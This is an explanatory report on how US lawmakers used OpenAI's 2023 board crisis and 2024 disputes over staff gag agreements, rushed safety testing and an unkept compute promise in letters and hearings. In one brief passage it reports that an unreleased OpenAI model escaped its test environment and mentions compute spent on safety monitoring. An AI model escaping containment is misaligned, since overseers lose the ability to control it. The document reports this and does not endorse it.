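# How US lawmakers have used the OpenAI governance crisis in hearings, oversight letters and bills

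## The OpenAI crisis and how Congress questions a company

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured so that it could take investors' money, while the nonprofit's board kept final authority over the whole organization. On 17 November 2023 that board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

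That removal and return (the 2023 firing) began a longer dispute. During 2024, former staff and journalists revealed contracts that kept departing employees from criticising the company, complaints about rushed safety work, and Altman's stakes in businesses that deal with OpenAI. The firing and these later disputes together make up the OpenAI crisis. Federal and state lawmakers then used it in letters, hearings and bills. It was useful to them partly because Altman had already told the Senate under oath that his company worked carefully.

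### What Altman told the Senate in May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the committee's printed record of the hearing, contains several statements that later events called into question. Altman said that OpenAI "conducts extensive testing" before releasing any new system and brings in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits. He said the company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, its latest model at the time. He also said that a nonprofit governed the company.

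Altman also suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. When Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards for AI models, similar to nutrition labels, Altman called it "a great idea" and said that independent audits were very important. Four senators sent him written questions afterwards, and the committee printed his replies.

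Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, was less trusting. He told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He said OpenAI had begun by promising to work free of any need for financial return and was now "largely beholden to Microsoft". His testimony put a version of the complaint about a charity losing its purpose in the Senate's record six months before the firing.

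### The test in India

A lapse had already happened by the time of that hearing, but the senators had no public account of it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI in 2021. Microsoft said the two firms agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include use in a partner's product. Microsoft said that GPT-4 had gone through this process.

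In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Semafor reported in February 2023 that Microsoft had not at first disclosed the test. In June 2024 a New York Times article, also carried by the NZ Herald, reported a more serious allegation from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. He said some colleagues believed that the Indian version of Bing contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft never got the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

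Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it and said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. Microsoft later reversed itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, recounted the reversal in a letter to Altman of 8 August 2024 and treated the missing approval as something Microsoft had admitted (U.S. Senate, 2024).

The incident probably caused little direct harm. Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about it in a 2026 trial, which TechCrunch covered in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She said the model itself posed no huge risk, but she worried about the precedent, because a company that expects its systems to become dangerous needs safety procedures that people reliably follow while the stakes are still low. It is less clear whether the episode contradicts Altman's testimony. He spoke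 of tests before "releasing" a system, and a partner's limited trial of the model may or may not count as a release. The partner's trial does look like the sort of thing the board existed to review under the two companies' own rule about downstream deployment.

### The 2023 firing

On 17 November, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for Altman's removal. A board review had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no example. The four directors behind the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he quit the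 company in protest.

The decision lasted five days. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and then the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a research team of its own. By Monday some 700 employees were threatening to leave. Fortune (2023) soon reported Altman's return, with D'Angelo the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. Another Fortune report (2023) said Sutskever regretted his part in the affair, by his own account. OpenAI announced a new board chaired by the technology executive Bret Taylor, with D'Angelo and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers as the other members. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat.

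Altman later conceded on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. California Insider reported that the remark came up at the 2026 trial, where he clarified that the outgoing board did technically fire him, rehire him and appoint its successors.

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024 but kept the report itself private, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The lawyers found that worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products had not prompted the decision, and neither had its finances, the speed of its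 work or what it had told investors and customers. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's findings clear Altman less fully than people tend to think. The firm also concluded that the statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the old board's reasons, which means the directors did act because they no longer believed him. The summary leaves open whether they were right to disbelieve him. A finding about the directors' motives is also weak evidence about the quality of OpenAI's safety work.

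The summary is, however, hard to reconcile with lawmakers' accounts of the firing as a safety dispute. Warren and Trahan told Altman that the board had ousted him partly over "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences", a phrase they took from a November 2023 Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the full report, and the summary comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how it reads. Still, the public evidence better supports a loss of trust as the explanation.

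The former directors have since given their side. After Toner spoke publicly in May 2024, Warren and Trahan quoted from the resulting coverage that Altman had a history of "withholding information" and misrepresenting what was going on at the company, until the directors "just couldn't believe" what he told them. Much of this came up again two years later in a federal court in Oakland, where Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company for abandoning its charitable goals. McCauley testified that she had growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit business, the Piedmont Exedra reported. In recorded testimony, Murati accused Altman of telling different people opposite things, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal,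 according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury was asked to decide only Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

### The disputes of 2024

After Altman returned, the dispute moved from the board to the staff. William Saunders, a research engineer, left in February 2024. Kokotajlo quit in April, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". In May Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on managing the risks of very powerful models, and Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes" had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Others followed, and by October Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for AGI, was also leaving. He said the company was disbanding the team.

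When the New York Times asked OpenAI in June about the insiders' charges, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". When Fortune (2024) asked in August about the departures of safety researchers, a spokesperson gave the same sentence.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign its exit agreement, which barred departing staff from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised OpenAI, could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Kokotajlo estimated his at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI responded that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the terms, and the company promised to drop the clause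 and release former employees from it.

On 4 June a group of insiders published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Thirteen people signed, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff and two with ties to Google DeepMind; six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested pay;
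2. an anonymous channel for concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent body;
3. freedom for staff to raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The reasoning behind the letter matters more for later legislation than the list does. Ordinary whistleblower laws bar employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing, but they mostly cover reports of illegal acts. Much of what worried the signatories was legal because no law yet regulated it, so an engineer who thought a model was dangerous might have no illegal act to report.

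Not everyone found the group persuasive. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article was about the Indian test, which Microsoft denied. That objection was fair in June but lost much of its force once Microsoft withdrew the denial, although one missed review is still weak evidence of general recklessness.

On July 12th the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had sped through its tests of GPT-4o, a new model, to meet a May launch date that the company had set for itself. Employees told the paper that they had "squeezed" the process. A spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", while another representative, unnamed, acknowledged that the timetable had been compressed. Fortune (2024) later put the time for safety testing at nine days, citing people familiar with the situation.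 That compares badly with the six months Altman had described to the Senate, although the comparison is rough because GPT-4o was a later member of the GPT-4 family and the company was not starting from nothing. Still, Altman had given the senators the impression that he was describing standard practice, and his own staff were now describing a rushed process.

A day later the Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. In a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts broke this rule. They said the contracts restricted criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving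 confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the rewards that Congress had created to encourage tip-offs. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to enforce the rule even if OpenAI had since fixed its contracts, so that other AI companies would take notice. Unlike the open letter, which was about dangers that no law covered, the complaint alleged that OpenAI had broken the law.

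### Four complaints

Lawmakers rarely took up the crisis whole. They picked out parts of it, and the parts fall under four complaints.

| Complaint | Events behind it | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The board could not oversee the chief executive | The 2023 firing; the accounts of Toner and McCauley | New directors and governance rules; WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not require removal |
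| The company silenced its staff | The exit agreements; the open letter of 4 June; the SEC complaint | It dropped the clause and said it had never taken back vested equity |
| The company rushed or starved safety work | The Indian test; the resignations; the GPT-4o reports | It "didn't cut corners" |
| Private interests bent a charity's purpose | Altman's stakes in firms that deal with OpenAI; Musk's lawsuit | A stronger conflicts policy and, reportedly, an audit committee |

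The evidence for these complaints varies widely in quality. The complaint about silenced staff is the best documented, because it concerns written contracts that the company itself abandoned. The outcome supports the complaint about failed oversight, since directors with full legal authority could not make Altman's dismissal last. Much of the evidence for the complaint about safety work comes from people who had left the company or spoke anonymously, and the company disputes most of it. The complaint about private interests starts from press reports that Altman's investment portfolio was worth at least $2.8 billion. His holdings are easy to establish, but it is harder to show that they changed a decision at OpenAI.

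### What Congress can make a company do

Congress might send a company under suspicion a letter, an invitation to a hearing or a subpoena, and only the subpoena is binding.

An oversight letter is a written request for information, and any member can send one. On 1 August, for example, Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman about the agreements in the SEC complaint (Grassley, 2024). His staff had already spoken with OpenAI's staff twice in July and asked for records. He put three sets of questions in writing and gave the company two weeks to answer. He attached no penalty for missing the deadline and could not have enforced one. A company that gets such a letter may answer in full, answer selectively or ignore it. The main pressure to reply comes from bad publicity and the chance that a committee will take stronger action.

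A hearing adds a public setting and usually an oath. Committees normally invite their witnesses, who can decline. Witnesses who knowingly lie about something material risk prosecution. Altman's assurances to Blumenthal illustrate the difference, because he gave some in private and others at a hearing. At a September 2024 hearing with former insiders, Blumenthal recalled that Altman had visited the senator's office and promised "safeguards, red teams, all kinds of guardrails" (red teams are people who attack a system to find its faults). Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records this account, but the account rests on Blumenthal's memory of a private conversation. Altman gave his hearing testimony under oath, and the official record contains it word for word.

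A subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. If the recipient refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, or go to court to enforce the order. Committee rules vary, but the power generally belongs to the chair or to a majority of the committee's members, so members of the minority party rely heavily on letters. In the summer of 2024, Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House. Grassley was the Budget Committee's ranking member, meaning its senior member from the minority party, and Trahan was in the House minority, so neither could subpoena OpenAI. Warren was in the Senate majority, but a senator acting alone has no subpoena power.

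When Warren and Trahan listed colleagues in Congress who shared their concern about AI whistleblowers, they cited letters dated 22 July and 1 August 2024, eight months after the firing and only weeks after the SEC complaint became public. Grassley did not mention the firing. These members seem to have written more because of the contracts than because of the firing.

Altman did not testify before Congress during the crisis. After May 2023, he next appeared on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers there as largely friendly, and Altman warned against rules that would slow American AI down. He and his former directors testified under oath about the firing only in a private lawsuit. That case also put his text messages into evidence. In one exchange from the days after his removal, Murati replied "Sam this is very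 bad" when he asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction (Fortune, 2026).

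## Letters to OpenAI in July and August 2024

Between 22 July and 8 August 2024, eight members of Congress sent Altman three letters. The first came from five senators, the second from Grassley, and the third from Warren and Trahan. All eight asked whether OpenAI's staff were free to speak. Their other concerns differed, and only Warren and Trahan mentioned Altman's 2023 firing.

### Five senators, twelve questions

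Brian Schatz of Hawaii led the first group of senators, which included three other Democrats (Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner) and Angus King, an independent from Maine. The text of their letter is on Schatz's website (U.S. Senate, 2024). The senators gave national security as one reason for writing. OpenAI was by then working with defence agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure, so a weakness at the company could also affect the government.

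They asked OpenAI twelve questions, several of them in parts, and requested answers by 13 August. In the four about staff, they asked whether OpenAI would confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements (promises never to criticise the company) and whether it would remove other terms that could punish people who spoke up. They also asked how it handled staff concerns about safety and cybersecurity, and whether it followed its own code for suppliers, which requires them to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

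In their question about other terms, the senators explicitly named tender offers, which are occasional share sales that OpenAI arranges. Staff depend on these sales because OpenAI is a private company and its shares cannot be sold on a stock exchange. A critic shut out of them would keep every share but have no easy way to turn them into money. The senators presumably named tender offers because a promise never to cancel anyone's equity would not cover them.

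Most of the other questions were about testing. The senators asked whether independent experts could examine OpenAI's systems before release, and whether the company would commit to giving US agencies its next major model for testing before launch. They also asked how it monitored for misuse after release and whether it would publish later assessments of models already in use. One question, about how OpenAI stopped foreign adversaries from stealing its models, came from a New York Times report of a hack and had little to do with the four complaints.

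The senators also asked about earlier promises, both from July 2023. They asked whether OpenAI would honor its promise to give a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very powerful AI. They also requested documents showing how it planned to meet the voluntary safety commitments it and other companies had made to the White House, which carry no legal penalty.

The lawmakers said the public had to be able to trust the "integrity of the company's governance structure" and asked whether outside experts would have a role in it. They were writing to Sam Altman but did not mention that the board had fired him.

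### OpenAI's reply of 31 July

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered nine days later, well before the deadline. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* and a Washington Post story that also ran in the Press Herald as *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reported some of his answers. Warren and Trahan quoted other answers the following week.

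| The senators' question | Kwon's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honor the 20 percent promise? | Yes, over several years and across the whole company |
| 2. Will it stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except where the agreement is mutual |
| 3. Will it remove other penalties, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It has never cancelled vested equity and will not |
| 4 and 6. Can staff raise concerns without retaliation? | They have an anonymous hotline, and the employee handbook forbids retaliation |
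| 7 and 8. Do outside experts take part in testing and governance? | More than 100 of them helped to assess GPT-4o; a new safety and security committee is reviewing the company's processes |
| 9. Will the government get the next model before release? | OpenAI is moving towards an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute |

Kwon evaded the question about tender offers. The senators had asked about access to share sales, but he wrote about vested equity, and a company can bar a former employee from a sale without canceling their equity. He also did not say whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, a factual question that was part of the senators' fourth question. Neither NDTV nor the Press Herald reported any answer on model theft, monitoring after release or later assessments.

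Kwon's statement on government testing fell short of the commitment the senators wanted, but an agreement on testing followed. On 29 August 2024, the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced that OpenAI had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. That December, the institute published results from tests it had run on OpenAI's o1 model before launch. The senators were not solely responsible for the agreement, since OpenAI and the institute were already negotiating when Kwon wrote.

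The exception for mutual agreements is harder to judge. In these agreements the company also promises not to criticise the employee, which a person leaving after a dispute may well want. But the company could also use the exception to keep preventing former employees from criticising it. The judgment depends largely on how many such agreements exist and who asked for them, and the reported answer does not include this information.

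### Grassley's three questions

Grassley wrote to OpenAI about its secrecy agreements the day after Kwon's reply. He had been campaigning against such agreements for over a decade, mostly those inside federal agencies, and he cited his own letters and statements going back to 2014. He also raised the hurried testing of GPT-4o, mainly to show why staff needed to be able to reach regulators.

Grassley first asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements, and requested copies of the new versions. He then asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought the company's permission to give information to federal authorities. He also asked for the records of each request and whether OpenAI had granted it. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 and how they had ended.

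The question about permission was the cleverest in the three letters because it tested the whistleblowers' charge that staff needed the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. If OpenAI had required consent, it should have had requests on file. A refusal would have been strong evidence for the complaint, but a lack of requests would have been ambiguous, because people who expect a refusal tend not to ask.

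OpenAI responded through the press. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. She added that OpenAI had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May and had since updated its documents. Her claim was broader than Kwon's statement to the senators two days before because she left out the exception for mutual agreements. She answered only part of Grassley's first question, since he had asked for the documents themselves, and none of his others. Grassley's spokesperson, Clare Slattery, told the Post that OpenAI had not yet provided the records his staff had been requesting since July.

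Grassley's deadline was 15 August, and no written answer from OpenAI appears to have become public. The following year, Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reported only that the company claimed to have corrected the agreements. Grassley's office mentioned the letter in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as background to a bill he introduced in 2025.

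### Warren and Trahan's account of the firing

The letter of 8 August is the longest and broadest of the three, with forty footnotes. Warren and Trahan recounted events from the test in India through the firing and the exit agreements to the SEC complaint, and presented them as a company repeatedly choosing profit over safety. Nearly all of their evidence came from newspapers, and some of it is weak.

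The two lawmakers' explanation of the firing is the biggest problem. Relying on the Reuters report, they blamed it partly on commercial haste. They never mentioned the WilmerHale findings, which count against that explanation and which OpenAI had summarised publicly five months earlier. If they distrusted the summary because it came from OpenAI, they could have said so. Both accounts may be partly right, because directors can worry about commercial haste and still fire a chief executive for something else, but the lawmakers would still lack good evidence for their version.

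Warren and Trahan were also careless with quotations. They wrote that "board members" had called Altman less than consistently candid, "adding" that they could not believe what he told them, which reads as a single statement by the board. The remark about candor comes from the board's announcement of November 2023, but the other comes from CNBC's report, six months later, of how one former director explained Altman's firing. The new board had meanwhile taken Altman's side. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported that two sitting directors had called him "highly forthcoming", though neither they nor the directors he had replaced were neutral.

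The lawmakers' letters were least accurate about the open letter of 4 June. Warren and Trahan, writing in August, dated it to "last month", though Grassley had given the correct date a week earlier. Warren and Trahan also wrote that the group behind it had announced it had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The signatories had addressed AI companies in general, and the quoted words were Kokotajlo's, written to his own team when he quit. The New York Times printed them in the same article that reported the open letter, which is probably how the mix-up happened.

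None of these errors is very serious alone, and the main events did happen. But they all make the revolt seem broader or more recent than the sources support. The articles cited in the letter's footnotes are better evidence about the firing than the letter itself.

Oddly, the errors make little difference to what Warren and Trahan asked of OpenAI, because none of their questions concerned the firing. They did not request the full WilmerHale report, which was the best document for checking their account, or ask whether the new board could remove Altman.

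### What Warren and Trahan asked

Their questions were better than their account of events. The questions were in five groups, with answers due by 22 August, and the first three groups started from what Kwon had just told the senators.

Kwon had said that OpenAI had a hotline for staff, the Integrity Line. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, what had resulted from them, and whether anyone had faced reprisals for using it. Kwon had also said that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation. They asked for every version since January 2022, and whether the handbook or an employee's contract would take precedence if the two conflicted. In the third group of questions, they asked for copies of the messages OpenAI had sent in May and July telling staff that it was releasing them from the old terms.

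The fourth group was about safety reviews. Warren and Trahan wanted a list of every time a product had bypassed these reviews, and a flowchart showing who could veto a launch and who could overrule the veto. They asked how capable a model had to be before it needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board. They also asked whether the planned agreement with the AI Safety Institute would let the institute delay or stop a release, which is a much stronger power than early access.

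The last group concerned Altman's investments. He controlled 7.6 percent of Reddit. When OpenAI announced a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, Reddit's shares rose 10.5 percent and his stake gained $69 million. He had also invested more than $1 million in Rain AI, a chip developer, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. Warren and Trahan asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy, a list of any investigations by its audit committee, and whether anyone had required Altman to sell holdings or stay out of decisions.

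These deals are a fair reason to ask about conflicts of interest. Warren and Trahan also suggested that Altman's position on both sides of the deals might push him to release products as fast as possible, regardless of safety. The examples do not show that, because his Reddit shares rose on a data deal, and he would have made the same money if OpenAI had spent another year testing the resulting model. The obvious risk in both cases is that OpenAI pays too much or picks the wrong partner because its chief executive gains.

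Set against the four complaints, the three letters overlap less than their dates might suggest:

| Complaint | Schatz and colleagues | Grassley | Warren and Trahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board could not oversee the chief executive | A passing reference to governance; no mention of the firing | Absent | They recount the firing but ask nothing about it |
| The company silenced its staff | Four questions | All three questions | Three of the five groups |
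| The company rushed or starved safety work | Most of the other questions | Background only | One group |
| Private interests bent a charity's purpose | A passing reference to the company's mission | Absent | One group |

The complaint about silenced staff was the only one on which all eight members made a specific request. It had the best documentary evidence, and a Republican with no particular interest in AI safety could share it with Democrats who did have that interest.

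No answer to Warren and Trahan appears to have become public either. Their questions about conflicts of interest were still unsettled two years later, when the House Oversight Committee (2026) opened its own inquiry and wrote to Altman about much the same subject.

### The 20 percent promise

Of Kwon's answers to the senators, the one about computing power has held up worst. When OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to getting it. About six anonymous sources told him that leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips, even though its total budget was far below the promised level. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

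The senators cited Kahn's article but left out the part that ties the shortage to the 2023 firing. Five of his sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse after the fight between Altman and the board. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. But another source said the trouble had been there from the start. If the five are right, their account is the most direct public evidence linking the firing to a loss of safety work, and none of the eight members used it.

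The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or even 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly everything in the last. The senators added to the confusion by asking about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources without specifying a date. The original promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, and the industry grows fast. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, a fifth of the old total is only a fiftieth of the new one.

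Kwon reaffirmed the commitment of at least 20 percent of the resources OpenAI "had secured", over several years, and wrote that it had always been meant for safety work across the company and not for one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI described the work as solving the problem of controlling AI far smarter than people. Kwon's "AI safety" is a much broader category. It could include useful but different work, such as building filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice today.

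Later reporting made the shortfall look worse. In April 2026 Tech Brew reported that a New Yorker investigation had found the team received only 1 or 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. An OpenAI representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which aims to prevent AI from wiping out humanity.

A figure of 20 percent came up again in August 2026, in a different sense. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing needed to monitor the company's systems at about 20 percent. This is not a research budget, and it does not show that OpenAI kept its 2023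 promise.

OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise, and on Kwon's reading it may already have done so. He counts any kind of safety work over several years towards a fifth of the company's 2023 computing power, which is a modest amount for OpenAI today, so the promise would be hard to break. But it mattered in 2023 because it seemed to guarantee serious resources for one very difficult problem. The team working on that problem did not get those resources, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year. The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI broke the promise as most people understood it, and that its later assurance to the senators was about a different promise.

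### The hotline and the promises to staff

OpenAI has treated its staff better, at least on paper. The Integrity Line was running before any of the letters, so it was not a concession to Congress. Kwon dated it to March 2024, while OpenAI (2026) now gives April. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company was already citing it when the insiders published their open letter.

In October 2024 OpenAI published its rules for raising concerns, the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy*. No other leading AI company had published such rules. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, called them "quite general" in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* and wondered how much of the exercise was public relations.

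The version OpenAI adopted in January 2026 is thirteen pages long and much more specific (OpenAI, 2026). Staff may report to outside authorities, including Congress and the SEC, without telling the company first, the opposite of the consent rule that the whistleblowers had described to the SEC. The compliance team runs the hotline and aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within thirty. It may also check later whether the person has suffered retaliation.

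Concerns about dangerous models follow a looser process. The compliance team reviews them with experts and can refer them to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. It can also conclude that the right people have already made the decision, and stop there. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The policy also lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to warn the public, as the insiders had asked to be able to do.

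The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders, had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI its criticisms. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says OpenAI fully or partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, and calls the new policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. It also identifies serious gaps: staff have no stated way to appeal, and it is unclear how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers and executives. The policy also doesn't commit OpenAI to reporting how people use the system, even to its own board. Such reporting would provide figures like the number of hotline reports, which Warren and Trahan asked for in 2024.

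The group's legal warning also bears on their question about which document takes precedence. A company's internal policy generally gives employees no rights they can enforce in court unless it says so explicitly, and most American technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them for almost any reason. An OpenAI engineer who is punished for reporting a danger would therefore need protection from a law, and outside California there may not be one that applies.

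Despite the promise against retaliation, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman in October 2026 about safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, and asked the company to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The letter shows that two years of improved written policies had not persuaded these members that staff were safe, though it does not establish why OpenAI fired the researchers.

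### What the letters could and could not get

The 2024 letters produced one substantial written answer, a statement signed by a senior OpenAI executive on 31 July. Until then, anyone who wanted to know what OpenAI meant by its 20 percent promise had to rely on a blog post and anonymous sources. Eight days later, Warren and Trahan were citing the statement by page number, and they based most of their questions about staff on it. Even Kwon's evasions were informative, because he could easily have said that OpenAI would let its critics take part in share sales if the company intended to.

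A signed reply carries far less legal weight than testimony. The federal law against false statements covers what people tell Congress only in limited settings, chiefly administrative matters and inquiries under a committee's authority. The five senators wrote in their own names, so a misleading answer to them would probably have carried no legal risk. The letters also added little new evidence. The lawmakers relied on published articles and the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, and when an article was wrong or they misread it, the mistake appeared on congressional letterhead.

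Testimony in 2026 partly answered one of Warren and Trahan's questions, which was who inside OpenAI could delay a launch. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety and security committee, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had used its power to delay releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

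## The September 2024 Senate hearing with former OpenAI insiders

On 17 September 2024, almost six weeks after Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman, a former OpenAI director and a former OpenAI researcher testified under oath before the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May 2023. The oath gave their statements a legal weight that the letters and Kwon's reply lacked. Blumenthal was still the subcommittee's chair and Hawley its senior Republican.

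The two senators jointly called the hearing, titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". It was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to Senator Blumenthal's office in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six and listed 21 witnesses. More than half of those at the first five hearings had ties to the technology industry. Leach argues that these witnesses introduced assumptions that the senators then repeated: AI will do enormous good, nobody can stop it, and America must stay ahead of China. People who accept all three will tend to see strict rules as futile or even unpatriotic.

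Hawley made the same complaint more bluntly in his opening remarks. He said that executives had made rosy predictions to the subcommittee and always seemed to have a large financial interest in them, while the witnesses at this hearing had less reason to promote the technology.

### The four witnesses

Helen Toner had joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was one of the four directors who removed Altman. William Saunders had spent three years at the company on the team that became superalignment, and he resigned in February 2024. The other two came from elsewhere in the industry. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked at Google, was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, but she spoke only for herself. David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023.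 He taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and advised a Californian group that helps write technology bills.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists no other witnesses. OpenAI had no representative there to dispute claims about the company or supply missing facts.

### Toner's case for outside rules

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) began by saying that outsiders often treat talk of AGI as science fiction or marketing, while many of the people trying to build it expect to succeed within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She said many of them also think the result could be disastrous. She found it jarring that companies with these expectations weren't more serious about how safe their systems needed to be and who should make the decisions.

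Her explanation was that the science is weak and the incentives to launch are strong. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how capable a model is or what risks it poses. Current methods for making models behave are "bandaids", she wrote, and will probably stop working as the models get smarter. The companies also need billions of dollars for chips and data centres, and they attract money and talent by appearing to lead the field. This pushes them to launch quickly, without a clear standard for when a model is safe enough. The launch date then determines how much safety work gets done, and she asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

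In the one sentence of her statement about OpenAI itself, she wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Sixteen months earlier, Altman (2023) had told the same subcommittee the opposite in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, writing that the controlling nonprofit, its mostly independent board and its caps on profit enabled OpenAI to put safe development first.

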